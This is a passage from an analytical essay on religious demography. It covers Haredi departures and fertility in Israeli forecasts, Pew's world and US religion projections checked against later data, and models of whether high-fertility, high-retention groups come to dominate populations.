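Of people aged 20 to 64 who grew up in Haredi homes, 13.3% no longer described themselves as Haredi, while only 1.8% of those raised in other Jewish homes had become Haredi. Joiners still outnumbered leavers, by 59,500 to 53,400, because other Jews were far more numerous. But in the younger cohort born between 1993 and 1997, leavers outnumbered joiners by about 7,300.

This estimate also depends on the definition of Haredi. A fifth of the leavers call themselves "very religious", and some of them may still live in Haredi neighbourhoods and send their children to Haredi schools. If we counted all the "very religious" leavers as Haredi, the departure rate would fall from 13.3% to 10.6%. A forecaster who uses school records to count Haredim but self-description to count departures may subtract people whose children still appear in those records.

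Regev and Gordon then added switching to the Bureau's forecast and left its other assumptions alone. This lowered the forecast for 2067 by 14%, from 6.78 million Haredim to 5.86 million. It also lowered their forecast share of Jews from 41% to 36%, and of all Israelis from about 33% to 29%. Over the fifty years, 420,000 people leave and 176,000 join. The forecast falls by far more than this net loss of 244,000 because those who leave go on to have fewer children, and raise them outside the community.

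This correction is smaller than the one Weinreb and Blass made. Their 15% is a net loss, with joiners already subtracted, while Regev and Gordon subtract about 14% of each Haredi cohort as leavers and then add the joiners. In the first five years of the projection, 13,300 joiners offset most of the 16,900 leavers. In the last five, there are 21,800 joiners and 78,700 leavers. The number of leavers rises faster because they come from the fast-growing Haredi minority, while joiners come from the slowly growing majority. The net loss from switching therefore increases as the Haredi population grows.

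### Fewer births and later marriages

Allowing for switching lowers the official figure for the 2060s by about four percentage points, which still leaves it far above 22%. The Haredi Institute also expects fewer births. It found that Haredi women averaged about 7.3 children two decades ago and 6.2 now, according to All Israel News' *Despite world-leading fertility, Israel’s demographic forecast shifts as ultra-Orthodox birthrates decline*. An earlier Israel Democracy Institute report, which JNS cites, also found a decline, though its figures were higher, from 7.7 in 2005 to 6.7 in 2016. The Haredi Institute attributes the decline to housing pressures, living costs, more attention to women's well-being and the growing number of Haredi women with degrees.

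Haredim are also marrying later. Israel National News reports that 46% of those aged 18 to 24 were married in 2014 and 36% are now. Later marriage slows growth by lengthening the time between generations. Weinreb and Blass add that it gives young people more single years, when they are most likely to leave.

We can use the generation formula applied to the Amish to compare the effects of fertility and retention. In the example below, Haredim start at 12.5% of Israelis in 2024, a generation lasts 27.5 years, and 2.1 children per woman is replacement level. Everyone else grows by 1.2% a year, the average in the Bureau's forecast to 2065.

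| Children per woman | Retention | Haredi growth per year | Share of all Israelis in 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 100% | 4.5% | 36% |
| 6.2 | 100% | 3.9% | 30% |
| 7.3 | 86.7% | 4.0% | 31% |
| 6.2 | 86.7% | 3.4% | 26% |

The fall in fertility and the loss of 13.3% of each generation have nearly the same effect, because the formula multiplies births by retention and each change reduces the product by about a seventh. Also lengthening the generation by a year and a half would lower the last figure from 26% to 25%. The example leaves out joiners, which makes the Haredi share too low, and doesn't add leavers to the rest of the population, which makes it too high.

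Even with today's fertility and departures, the example stays above 22%. It would reach 22% if Haredi fertility averaged about 5.3 from now on. The last row of the table would also end at 22% if the rest of the population grew faster, at about 1.75% a year, which is Regev and Gordon's figure for the recent growth of non-Haredi Jews.

Malach and colleagues object that the Haredi Institute assumes the non-Haredi Jewish population will keep growing at today's rate, although its growth has clearly slowed over the past decade. The Bureau forecasts much slower growth for this group, averaging less than 0.9% a year between 2017 and 2067. So whether the Haredi share in 2065 is 22% or 26% may depend less on Haredi families than on how many children other Israelis have.

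### The case for the higher forecasts

Forecasters have predicted a fall in Haredi births before, and the Bureau had to raise its forecast by 800,000 people. Weinreb and Blass, who expect slower Haredi growth, concede that demographers had always been wrong when they forecast falling Haredi fertility. The decline since the mid-2000s is better established than those predictions were, but nobody knows whether it will continue. In its last two reports, the Haredi Institute put fertility at 6.1 and then 6.2 children per woman.

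Part of the decline may also be temporary. When young women postpone marriage, the total fertility rate drops immediately, but the postponed births appear only years later. If women who marry at 23 end up with as many children as those who married at 20, the rate will partly recover. Demographers won't know whether this has happened until women now in their twenties have finished having children.

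The Bureau forecasts that the Haredi population will grow by about 3.9% a year on average between 2015 and 2065. By the generation formula, that growth requires about six children per woman if nobody leaves, so the forecast does not depend on women continuing to have seven. Today's fertility rate of 6.2 is therefore compatible with the official 32%, but further declines would not be.

The Haredim are also very young. In 2015 they were 11% of Israelis but 19% of children under 15. As those children become parents, the Haredi share will rise for decades even if each couple has fewer children than their own parents did.

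Departures might decline too. Regev and Gordon found that 5.4% of people raised Hasidic had left, compared with 8.6% of Lithuanians and 26.4% of Sephardim. Many leavers come from families that had joined only a generation earlier, often in the 1990s, when the Sephardi party Shas was gaining power and child allowances were generous. Among people aged 19 to 25 who attended Haredi high schools, 30.7% of those whose parents had not attended such schools no longer called themselves Haredi, compared with 5.5% of those whose parents had. As the children of the families that joined in that period grow up, they will make up fewer of the young people at risk of leaving.

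However, the 5.5% figure understates the leaving rate for established families as a whole, because it excludes children who left before high school and people who will leave after 25. There is also little sign that the rate is falling in recent cohorts. By 2017, 10.3% of those born between 1983 and 1987 had left, compared with 12.8% of those born ten years later, who had had much less time to leave.

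The official 32% is therefore hard to defend as a central estimate for 2065, since it assumes no net departures. The forecasts of 20% to 22% depend on either a further fall in Haredi fertility or unusually strong growth among everyone else. For 2050, the evidence supports a figure near 22%. The Bureau usually updates its forecast every five years, according to Hayadan, but in January 2026 it had not yet replaced the one based on 2015 data. By then, Malach and colleagues had seen preliminary results of the new forecast, which were close to their own.

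## Projecting many groups at once: the world's religions

Projecting all the world's religions together is harder than projecting one group, such as the Amish or the Haredim, against everyone else. Religions exchange members, so every person who leaves one group has to be added to another. Pew Research Center's *The Future of World Religions* (2015) projected eight groups from 2010 to 2050: Christians, Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists, Jews, followers of folk religions, followers of other religions, and the religiously unaffiliated (atheists, agnostics and people who identify with no religion in particular). Pew expected the unaffiliated share of the world's population to fall from 16.4% to 13.2%, even though their numbers were rising in Europe and North America. Pew has since published figures for 2020, which allow a check on the projection's first decade.

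### One five-year step

The researchers used cohort-component projection, the method behind Israel's official forecast. The English economist Edwin Cannan first suggested it in 1895. Since the 1970s, computers have made it practical to run a "multistate" version, in which people can also move between categories such as religions.

The projection starts from a count of each religion's members in 2010, which Pew Research Center based on about 2,500 censuses, surveys and population registers. For each country, Pew's researchers divided the members of each religion by sex and into 20 age groups. A survey of a thousand people leaves very few in each of the 40 resulting groups, so they smoothed survey results across neighbouring ages and then scaled the groups to match national totals. They also corrected for some misreporting. In India, for instance, some Christians from the lowest castes register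 as Hindus because certain state benefits are open only to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. Pew therefore raised the Christian share of India's 2001 population from 2.3% to 2.6%.

The model then moves each country forward five years at a time. In simplified form, the number of people in religion g who have just moved up from age group a is

N_g(a + 5, t + 5) = S(a) × Σ_h [N_h(a, t) × w_hg(a)] + M_g(a).

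N_h(a, t) is the number of people in religion h and age group a at time t. S(a) is the fraction who survive the next five years, and w_hg(a) is the fraction of h's members who belong to g at the end of those five years. M_g(a) is net migration. The sum runs over all eight groups, including g itself, whose members mostly stay.

The survival rate S has no subscript for religion because hardly any data exist on how life expectancy differs between religions in the same country. The model gives Nigerian Christians and Nigerian Muslims the same death rates.

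The model fills the youngest age group by multiplying the number of women of each age and religion by their birth rate, and it assigns every child the mother's religion. Average fertility in each country follows the United Nations' medium forecast, while the gaps between religions within a country narrow until they vanish in 2110. Pew based this convergence on evidence that the descendants of immigrants adopt local family sizes within a few generations. The assumption excludes any lasting evolutionary advantage for high-fertility groups, but the gaps close only partway by 2050.

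Migration is harder to estimate because few countries record it well. The researchers inferred the flows from changes in the number of foreign-born residents, then estimated the migrants' religions separately, since migrants often differ in religion from the people they leave behind. Christians were about 4% of the population of the Middle East and North Africa but 13% of those moving from there to the United States. Migration cancels out globally but affects regional projections. Pew projected that Muslims would be 10.2% of Europe's population in 2050, or 8.4% without further migration.

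Switching rates come from surveys that ask adults which religion they grew up in and which they belong to now. The model gives the next generation the same rates as adults who were aged 18 to 54 when surveyed. It allows each person one switch, between the ages of 15 and 29, and spreads the switches over three five-year steps. If 20% of people who grew up Christian have become unaffiliated, the model moves about 7.2% of the remaining Christians at each step, which leaves 80% after three steps (0.928³ ≈ 0.80).

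### Countries without switching data

Pew had usable surveys on religious switching for only 70 countries, with 43% of the world's people. In its main projection, it assumed that nobody switched in other countries, much as Israel's official forecasters did for the Haredim. In an alternative version, it applied rates from similar countries to another 85, using American rates for Canada, for example. It assumed no switching in any version for the remaining 43 countries, including China and India.

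Zero was a reasonable guess for India, where censuses and surveys gave no sign that switching was changing the size of religious groups. The researchers had no reliable information on switching in China, even though by their count it had 62% of the world's unaffiliated people. Surveys of 19 Muslim-majority countries recorded very few people leaving Islam, but some respondents may have hidden that they had left, because leaving can carry severe penalties, including death in some countries.

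### The forecast for 2050

| Group | Children per woman, 2010–15 | Share of world, 2010 | Projected share, 2050 | Net gain from switching, 2010–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 2.7 | 31.4% | 31.4% | −66 million |
| Muslims | 3.1 | 23.2% | 29.7% | +3 million |
| Unaffiliated | 1.7 | 16.4% | 13.2% | +61 million |
| Hindus | 2.4 | 15.0% | 14.9% | about 0 |
| Buddhists | 1.6 | 7.1% | 5.2% | −3 million |
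| Folk religions | 1.8 | 5.9% | 4.8% | +3 million |
| Other religions | 1.7 | 0.8% | 0.7% | +2 million |
| Jews | 2.3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | −0.3 million |

In *The future size of religiously affiliated and unaffiliated populations*, Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2015) explain the forecast for the unaffiliated. Women with a religion had 2.59 children on average, against 1.65 for women without one. They were also younger, with a median age of 28 rather than 34, so more of them had their childbearing years ahead. Switching favoured the unaffiliated, but a net gain of 61 million people over forty years is less than 1% of the 9.3 billion people projected for 2050.

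These averages mostly reflect where people live. About three-quarters of the unaffiliated lived in Asia and the Pacific, mostly in China and Japan, where populations are ageing and families are small. In Europe and North America, unaffiliated women were younger than religious women. Hackett and colleagues expected the number of unaffiliated people to grow from 59 million to 111 million in North America but fall from 858 million to 838 million in Asia and the Pacific. They criticised forecasts of religion's decline that ignored demography, including Abrams and colleagues' model, which included only switching.

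They also tested how much the result depended on switching. Tilting the rates by 50% in favour of the unaffiliated raised their projected share in 2050 from 13.2% to 14.3%, still below the starting level. But the test only scaled up rates measured in surveys, so countries modelled with no switching still had none.

### A new definition in China

Pew's 2025 study of the decade from 2010 to 2020 puts the unaffiliated at 24.2% of the world's population in 2020. The earlier report put them at 16.4% in 2010, but almost all of the difference comes from a change in how Pew measures religion in China.

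The 2015 report combined Chinese survey questions about identity, belief and practice. It counted people as Buddhists, for instance, if they said they believed in "Buddhism or Buddha". The new study uses only a question about formal religious identity, which usually contains the word *zongjiao*. Chinese speakers take this to mean organised religion, so people who make offerings to deities often answer that they have none. The change raised the estimated unaffiliated share of China's 2010 population from 52% to 87%. Since China had nearly a fifth of the world's people, this added almost seven points to the world figure, which rose from 16% to 23%.

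Neither definition is obviously right. The old one came closer to describing what Chinese people believe and do, but the new one is easier to compare across countries and over time. The forecast of 13.2% for 2050 used the old definition, so the figure of 24.2% for 2020, which uses the new one, doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Testing the forecast requires comparing rates of change instead.

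### The first decade

Under the new definition, the unaffiliated share of the world's population rose from 23.3% to 24.2%, although the forecast had projected a decline. Pew Research Center attributes much of this growth to people leaving religion, especially Christianity. The Christian share fell by 1.8 points to 28.8%, while the Muslim share rose by 1.8 points to 25.6%.

The table below shows the growth advantages, calculated from log odds, that the forecast and the outcome imply, next to the switching rates that Pew Research Center calculated for adults aged 18 to 54.

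| Group | Left, per 100 raised in it | Joined, per 100 raised in it | Growth advantage per year, 2010–50 forecast | Growth advantage per year, 2010–20 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated | 7.5 | 24.2 | −0.6% | +0.5% |
| Christians | 17.1 | 5.5 | 0.0% | −0.9% |
| Buddhists | 22.1 | 12.3 | −0.8% | −1.9% |
| Muslims | about 1 | about 1 | +0.8% | +1.0% |
| Hindus | about 1 | about 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

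The forecast was accurate for Muslims and Hindus, who seldom switch, and inaccurate for the three groups with a lot of switching. We would expect this if the researchers had projected births fairly accurately but underestimated how many people would leave religion. The comparison is rough because the forecast rates are forty-year averages and need not have applied evenly from the start. The Buddhist figures are the least reliable because they depend heavily on China.

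The new switching rates come from 117 countries that are home to 92% of the world's adults under 55, including China and India. Pew Research Center again assumed no switching in the other 84 countries and territories. The Chinese survey did not ask people which religion they were raised in, so the researchers used the religion each person's mother had when that person was 14. The rates cover several decades of switching, since a 54-year-old may have left a religion in the 1980s.

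China has a large effect on the trend in the world's unaffiliated share as well as on its level. The unaffiliated share of China's population rose from 87% in 2010 to 90% in 2020. Three percent of China's population is about 43 million people, or roughly half a percentage point of the world's population. More than half of the worldwide rise of 0.9 points may therefore come from a small shift in Chinese survey answers. Some Chinese Christians may conceal their religion, and nobody knows whether concealment is becoming more common. Without the Chinese shift, the world's unaffiliated share still rises slightly instead of falling. Hackett and colleagues had thought any error in China would probably go the other way, because some observers believed that religious groups there were growing.

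The forecast for 2050 could still be right about the direction. A net gain of 16.7 people for every 100 raised without a religion does not make up for a fertility rate of 1.65 children per woman. With replacement at 2.1 children per woman, each unaffiliated generation would be (1.65/2.1) × 1.167, or 0.92, times the size of the one before, while the religious population would keep growing despite losing members.

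Switching also affects a group's size sooner than low fertility does. A person who leaves a religion changes the groups' shares at once, but a group with small families can keep growing for decades while its large middle-aged generations are still alive. China's fertility fell below replacement in the early 1990s, but its population started shrinking only about thirty years later. The unaffiliated were therefore likely to do best in the first decade of the forecast.

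On the new scale, a decline as steep as the one forecast in 2015 would have taken the unaffiliated share of the world's population from 23.3% to about 19% by 2050. That share has since risen to 24.2%, so to reach 19% it would have to shrink by about 1% a year for thirty years, compared with the 0.6% originally forecast. This could happen if disaffiliation slows or if Africa's religious populations grow fast enough, but the rise in the first decade has made it less likely.

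The forecast for the two largest religions has also changed. The 2015 report projected that Christians would still slightly outnumber Muslims in 2050. In *The Future of World Religions*, Pew's new projections for 2020 to 2070, Diamant (2026) expects Muslims to become the largest group soon. If the pace of 2010–20 continued, they would overtake Christians in about 2030.

### An early objection from the United States

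The 2015 report projected that Christians would decline from 78.3% of Americans in 2010 to 66.4% in 2050. Within months, the economist John Quiggin questioned this in *Demography and irreligion* (John Q, 2015), a post on the blog Crooked Timber. Another Pew survey had just found that fewer than 60% of Americans born since 1981 were Christian, and about 70% of those born between 1965 and 1980. These two groups would make up most of the adults in 2050, and their Christian shares were already close to or below 66.4%. The forecast therefore seemed plausible only if more people moved from no religion to Christianity than the reverse, or if a new generation was more Christian than its parents.

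One reader replied that immigration would keep up the Christian share, since official projections had the foreign-born rising from 13% of the population to 19%. Quiggin answered that even if the additional 6% were all Christian and everyone else stayed at 60%, the total would be only 62.4%. The reader then pointed out, fairly, that immigrants also have children. Religious Americans also have higher fertility, but both effects would have had to be large to close the remaining gap of four percentage points.

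Pew estimated that the United States was 64.0% Christian and 29.7% unaffiliated in 2020, so the Christian share was already below the level projected for 2050 and the unaffiliated share was already above it. Some of the change may be due to a move from telephone to online surveys, because people can answer differently when no interviewer is listening. But a telephone survey had already found that only 71% of adults were Christian in 2014.

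The model's design probably explains much of the error. It held switching constant and assumed that nobody left their religion after about age 30. But according to Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off*, every American birth cohort became less religious as it aged between 2007 and 2023–24.

Quiggin suspected the same problem in other rich countries. Between 2010 and 2020, the Christian share did fall by at least five percentage points in 40 countries and territories, including a 20-point fall in Australia. His objection matters less for the world as a whole. Suppose 42% of Americans are unaffiliated in 2050, rather than the 26% in the 2015 forecast. In a country of about 400 million people, that would add 64 million to the unaffiliated, or only 0.7% of the projected world population.

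### American scenarios to 2070

For Pew Research Center's *Modeling the Future of Religion in America* (2022), researchers replaced the single forecast with four scenarios. All of them start in 2020 with a population that is 64% Christian, 30% unaffiliated and 6% of other religions, and they differ only in switching:

| Scenario | Assumption about switching | Christians, 2070 | Unaffiliated, 2070 |
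|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | Nobody changes religion after 2020 | 54% | 34% |
| Steady switching | By age 30, 31% of people raised Christian become unaffiliated and 21% of those raised unaffiliated become Christian | 46% | 41% |
| Rising disaffiliation with a limit | Each generation leaves Christianity at a higher rate until retention reaches about 50% | 39% | 48% |
| Rising disaffiliation without a limit | The rate keeps rising | 35% | 52% |

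The new model corrects two weaknesses of the old one. In every scenario except the first, another 7% of people raised Christian leave the religion after age 30. Children also no longer take their mother's religion automatically, because a survey of parents and teenagers found that only about 85% of teenagers shared it.

The Christian share of the population falls by ten percentage points even if nobody switches religion, because Christians are older on average than the unaffiliated. But switching makes a difference of up to 19 points by 2070, and Pew found that it mattered far more than fertility or how often parents pass on their religion. The speed of the decline in the United States therefore depends mainly on how many people leave Christianity, even though births do more to determine the shares of Muslims and Hindus worldwide.

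Pew considered the third scenario the closest fit to recent patterns. It based the 50% limit on figures from other countries. In 79 of them, about half or more of people raised Christian were still Christian in their thirties and forties, and the lowest figure was 49%, in Britain. Pew modelled no scenario in which more Americans become Christian, because it saw no such trend to extend.

### The pause in Christian decline

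Since then, the decline has slowed. Pew's surveys found that 60% to 64% of American adults were Christian each year from 2019 to 2024. Baptist News Global puts the share at 64% in 2020 and 62% in 2025. Christianity Daily's *7 in 10 Americans Identify With a Religion* (2026) reports that 70% of adults identified with a religion in 2026, compared with 71% in 2020. A survey of 40,000 adults by the polling organisation PRRI (2026) found that 66% were Christian in 2025, almost the same as the year before.

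These results are weak evidence against the steepest scenarios. If we spread each projected decline evenly over time, the Christian share falls by about one percentage point every five years with no switching, two with steady switching, and three with disaffiliation that rises up to a limit. The measured fall from 64% to 62% is closest to steady switching, but a one-point sampling error in either survey could make another scenario fit better.

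The age gap makes a lasting halt to the decline in the Christian share unlikely. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 80% of the oldest adults were Christian, compared with 46% of those aged 18 to 24. Suppose that each year 1.5% of adults die and an equal number of young people reach adulthood, and that 80% of those who die and 46% of the new adults are Christian. The Christian share would then fall by about half a point a year, or 2.5 points in five years, even if no living adult changed religion. The apparent plateau may therefore be a slow decline that is hard to see in yearly surveys.

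For the share to hold steady, adults would have to become more religious as they age, or new generations would have to be more religious than their parents. Cooperman (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, finds no clear evidence that any cohort Pew can follow over time has become more religious in recent years. Among adults aged 18 to 24, 26% are former Christians and 5% are converts to Christianity, according to Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America*.

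The youngest adults are no less religious than people a few years older, which is the most hopeful sign for the churches. But many of these young adults still live with their parents, and the same pattern appeared in 2007, when 52% of the youngest adults attended services at least monthly, compared with 49% of the next age group. By 2014, attendance had fallen in both groups, and the younger group had dropped well below the older one.

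## Judging whether high-fertility groups win in the long run

Pew's projections stop at 2050 or 2070. Some writers have projected births much further ahead and concluded that low fertility cannot last. If people tend to have about as many children as their parents did, those from large families make up more of each generation, and average fertility eventually rises. Critics reply that large families are getting smaller and that many of the children leave the group.

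A high-fertility group could "win" by raising its share of the population, or by growing enough to make a shrinking population grow. Gaining share is much easier, because a group can do it just by shrinking more slowly than its neighbours.

### The case for a rebound

Suppose half the women in a population have three children and the other half have one. The average is two, but three-quarters of the children grow up in families with three children. If every daughter has as many children as her mother did, the average rises to 2.5 in the next generation and 2.8 in the one after, without anyone changing her mind about family size.

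Eric Kaufmann applied this reasoning to religion in his book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010). Religious people have more children than secular people, and the strictest believers have the most. Kaufmann expected loosely attached believers to leave and the committed core that remained to supply the growth from then on.

*Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Eric Kaufmann's predictions in that book with later events. The United States became less religious instead of more. Evangelical Protestants, one of the groups he expected to grow, declined, especially among the young. The Quiverfull movement, whose members reject birth control, had only tens of thousands of followers in 2010. Even if it doubled every 18 years, it would be less than 1% of the American population in 2100.

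The review finds good evidence that strict believers are gaining on moderates within Christianity and Judaism, partly because moderates leave religion altogether. Outside Israel, it finds much weaker evidence that they are gaining on everyone else in their countries. It also notes that religious families in Europe and the United States have been larger than secular ones for centuries, yet the secular share of the population has grown.

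The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar case about insular groups in general. He thinks the dominant world culture is drifting towards population decline, which leaves the future to groups that keep apart from it. According to a reader's comment on the *Retrospective*, one remedy Hanson considers is to found new subcultures that keep most of modern culture but copy the high fertility and insularity of the strict religious groups.

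Robert Rowthorn, a Cambridge economist, added genes to the argument. He started from the World Values Survey, in which people who attended services more than once a week had 2.5 children on average and those who never attended had 1.6, as Religion News Service reports. In his model, a person's religion determines family size, while a gene affects how likely they are to switch into or out of religion. People in the model marry only within their own group, according to *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*.

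The economist Jason Collins explains in a blog post, *Heritability of religion and fertility*, that people who abandon religion still carry the gene, so it also spreads among the secular. According to Neatorama's *Quick* (2011), the gene eventually becomes predominant even if many people leave religion, but the religious share of the population settles below 100%.

Even if everyone carried Rowthorn's gene for religiosity, the religious share of the population would stay below 100%, by an amount that depends on how many people switch. Suppose religious women have 2.5 children on average and secular women have 1.6. If 20% of children raised religious leave and 5% of those raised secular join, the religious share settles at about 53%. If only 10% leave, it settles at about 75%. Rates of leaving have changed by more than 10 percentage points within a generation or two, which is too fast for genes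 to be the main cause. Rowthorn's model is therefore a poor guide to how religious a society will be, even if he is right about the gene.

### Fertility as a heritable trait

Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, leave out religion and treat family size itself as partly genetic. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. Most estimates for fertility in modern societies are between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3. In a study of Danish twins, heritability was close to zero before family sizes fell and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. One explanation is that contraception and new opportunities gave inherited differences in personality, or in the wish for children, more influence over family size.

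The United Nations forecast assumes that fertility in countries that have completed the fall will fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replace that average with an equation that breeders of plants and animals also use:

change in fertility per generation = h²(θ − f).

Here h² is heritability, f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average size of the family a child grows up in. When families differ in size, θ is larger than f because large families contain more of the children. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes θ equal to f + 1. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 every five years.

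This raises the forecasts for the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman for world fertility and from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion for world population. The forecast for North American fertility rises from 1.85 to 2.67, a difference of 0.82, which is about what sixteen five-year steps of 0.05 would add.

The equation puts no upper limit on fertility, and over ten generations it would add three children per woman. Selection should slow well before then, because it uses up the genetic differences it acts on. Collins and Page explain the low heritability of fertility in earlier centuries in the same way.

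A more serious problem is that heritability describes only why fertility differs among women in the same society. It doesn't limit how far a change that affects all of them, such as more expensive housing, can lower the average. Collins and Page accept that cultural or environmental changes could speed up or delay the rise in fertility.

So far, those changes have been stronger than selection. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) count the children that women born in the same years have over their lives, a measure that postponed births do not distort. Wherever this number has fallen to a low level, it has not recovered. Selection may still have kept fertility slightly higher than it would otherwise have been, since an upward effect of 0.3 per generation is easy to miss during a larger fall.

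Families began to shrink earlier in France than in other countries, so selection for higher fertility has had longer to work there. Some readers of the *Retrospective* think this is why fertility is higher in France than in Germany. Others reply that French fertility is still below replacement after two centuries of selection, and that immigrant families may account for some of the difference.

### Children multiplied by retention

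The case for a rebound also needs the children of large families to have large families themselves. By the growth formula used for the Amish, a group that nobody joins grows only if

C × ρ > 2.

Here C is the number of children per couple and ρ is retention. A group that keeps 90% of its children needs 2.2 children per couple, one that keeps 70% needs 2.9, and one that keeps half needs 4. These figures should be slightly higher to allow for people who die young.

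Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, derive the condition in terms of mothers and daughters, then show that a population can shrink even when some people join the high-fertility group. In their example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and other women have 0.33. Of the high-fertility women's daughters, 80% stay in the group, while 25% of the other women's daughters join it.

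Three-quarters of the women in this population end up in the high-fertility group, but the population still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. A survey would find that daughters resemble their mothers and that one group is well above replacement, the two facts that advocates of a rebound usually cite.

Arenberg and colleagues also doubt that high-fertility groups will stay above replacement. They counted the children women had by age 30 in 48 mostly developing countries, which have nearly 45% of the world's people. The number fell from older to younger cohorts in all but two countries. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling, and urban or rural residence, and the number fell in all 16. Postponed births do not explain the trend, because the number of children at later ages fell too.

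In a US survey, completed family size was about 20% smaller for women born in the 1970s than for those born in the 1940s, among both religious and non-religious women. The share of Americans in the survey who were religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, even though religious people had larger families.

This is strong evidence about large, open populations but weaker evidence about closed ones. Rural Muslim women in southern India do not run their own schools or expel members who break the rules. Amish fertility has fallen much less than fertility in most of these countries.

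A parallel fall in fertility also barely changes how the groups' shares shift. A group with 2.4 children per couple and 75% retention shrinks by a tenth in each generation. If its neighbours have 1.2 children per couple, they shrink by nearly 40%, so the group's share rises quickly. Arenberg and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that selection guarantees population growth, but much less reason to doubt that high-fertility groups will gain share.

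### A supply of new lifestyles

In the simulations in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014), people inherit a preference for a lifestyle with many children or few, but learn the lifestyle itself from their parents and other role models. At the start, 80% would prefer a low-fertility lifestyle, according to a review, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. They have large families anyway because there is nobody to learn the alternative from.

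Once a few people adopt a low-fertility lifestyle, it spreads quickly among those already inclined to it, and average fertility drops. The minority who prefer large families even when they can see the alternative then have more children than everyone else. Their preference passes reliably from parent to child, so their descendants eventually become the majority and fertility recovers.

In a hypothetical population, 20% of people have three children per couple, the rest have 1.5, and all children stay in their parents' group. The odds of belonging to the high-fertility group then double each generation. After two generations, the group makes up half the population, and the average number of children per couple has risen from 1.8 to 2.25.

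In simulations by Kolk and colleagues, fertility stays low only if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing. This is plausible because people who resist one such lifestyle will not necessarily resist the next. For example, children from a family that has avoided city careers for three generations may still adopt a lifestyle that does not exist yet.

In the invented example, a new lifestyle that attracted a third of the large families' children in every generation would hold the high-fertility group at a constant size, since two of each couple's three children would stay and replace their parents. New lifestyles therefore have the same effect as lower retention. Arenberg and colleagues show that fertility can also stay low without new lifestyles, if enough children keep leaving for a single existing one. In the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had described how cultural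 and biological transmission could together keep fertility falling.

### Parents who choose how hard to try

The models so far treat retention as a fixed number. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001), parents decide how much effort to put into retention. They care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own values, so they want the children to share those values.

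Let p be the share of adults in group A. Parents in A succeed in passing on their identity at home with probability d_A. If they fail, the child copies a random adult, who belongs to A with probability p. Retention is therefore d_A + (1 − d_A)p. If family sizes are equal, the share changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(d_A − d_B).

This is the share equation again, with the difference in parents' success as the growth advantage.

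Parents' effort at home makes a difference only when the child would otherwise have copied someone from the other group. For parents in A, this happens with probability 1 − p, where p is A's share of the population. If effort d has a disutility of d²/2, these parents choose d_A = v_A(1 − p), where v_A, a number below one, measures how much they want children like themselves. Parents in either group try harder and succeed more often at home when their group is small, so neither group disappears. A's share settles at v_A/(v_A + v_B), where v_B is the same measure for parents in B.

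Larger families raise this level without taking it to 100%. If couples in A and B have n_A and n_B children, A's share settles at

n_A v_A / (n_A v_A + n_B v_B).

If both groups care equally and A has twice as many children, A ends up with two-thirds of the population.

Retention also changes as the group grows. With v_A = 0.9, A keeps 89% of its children when it is 1% of the population, but only 72% when it is a little under half. As A grows further, retention rises again because most of the adults a child might copy belong to A. A forecaster who measured retention while the group was small and assumed it would stay constant would predict too much growth.

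The model assumes that parents and the wider society can substitute for each other in passing on a trait. Bisin and Verdier also consider a case in which parents succeed only if a role model outside the family shares their trait. Small groups then shrink and large ones take over. In a third version, parents also choose their children's neighbours, friends and teachers, and the population stays mixed. That version is closest to the Amish and the Haredim, who use separate schools and settlements to control whom their children might copy.

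### Ten generations of composition

Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, fit a version of this model to American and world data and conclude, contrary to Arenberg and colleagues, that groups with high fertility and high retention persist, gain share and eventually make the total population grow. In the world simulation, which covers ten generations (nearly three centuries), Islam becomes the largest religious tradition.

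The simulated American population grows when it is divided by religion but shrinks when it is divided by race. Both simulations describe the same country, so at least one of the totals must be wrong. They differ partly because they use different measures of fertility. The simulation by race uses total fertility rates from 2023, which are below replacement for nearly every group (1.95 for Hispanic women, for example). The simulation by religion uses completed family sizes, such as 3.4 for Latter-day Saints and 2.4 for Muslims. These come from women who have finished having children, so they reflect the higher birth rates of earlier decades.

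The religious groups also differ more in fertility and retention than the racial groups do. Wider differences speed up the change in composition, which adds to the growth.

Whether the mixed population grows or shrinks depends on the starting fertility figures. If parents in both groups care equally about passing on their identity, the long-run average family size is (n_A² + n_B²)/(n_A + n_B). With three children per couple in A and 1.5 in B, the average is 2.5 and the population grows. If fertility in both groups were a fifth lower, as it was for American women born in the 1970s compared with those born in the 1940s, the average would be 2.0 and the population would slowly shrink, though A would still end up with two-thirds of it.

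Parents in the model also choose how many children to have. They have more as their group's share rises, because each child is then more likely to turn out like them. This helps high-fertility groups keep their lead as they grow. But in real populations, the fertility of such groups has usually fallen over time.

Galiani and Sosa argue that humanity is unlikely to die out even if fertility is below replacement in every country. This claim is better supported than their forecast of renewed growth within ten generations. A country with a low average can still contain a group well above replacement, and one such group is enough to prevent extinction if its fertility stays that high. The forecast requires a much stronger assumption, that today's differences between groups will last for centuries.

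### Where the disagreement can be measured

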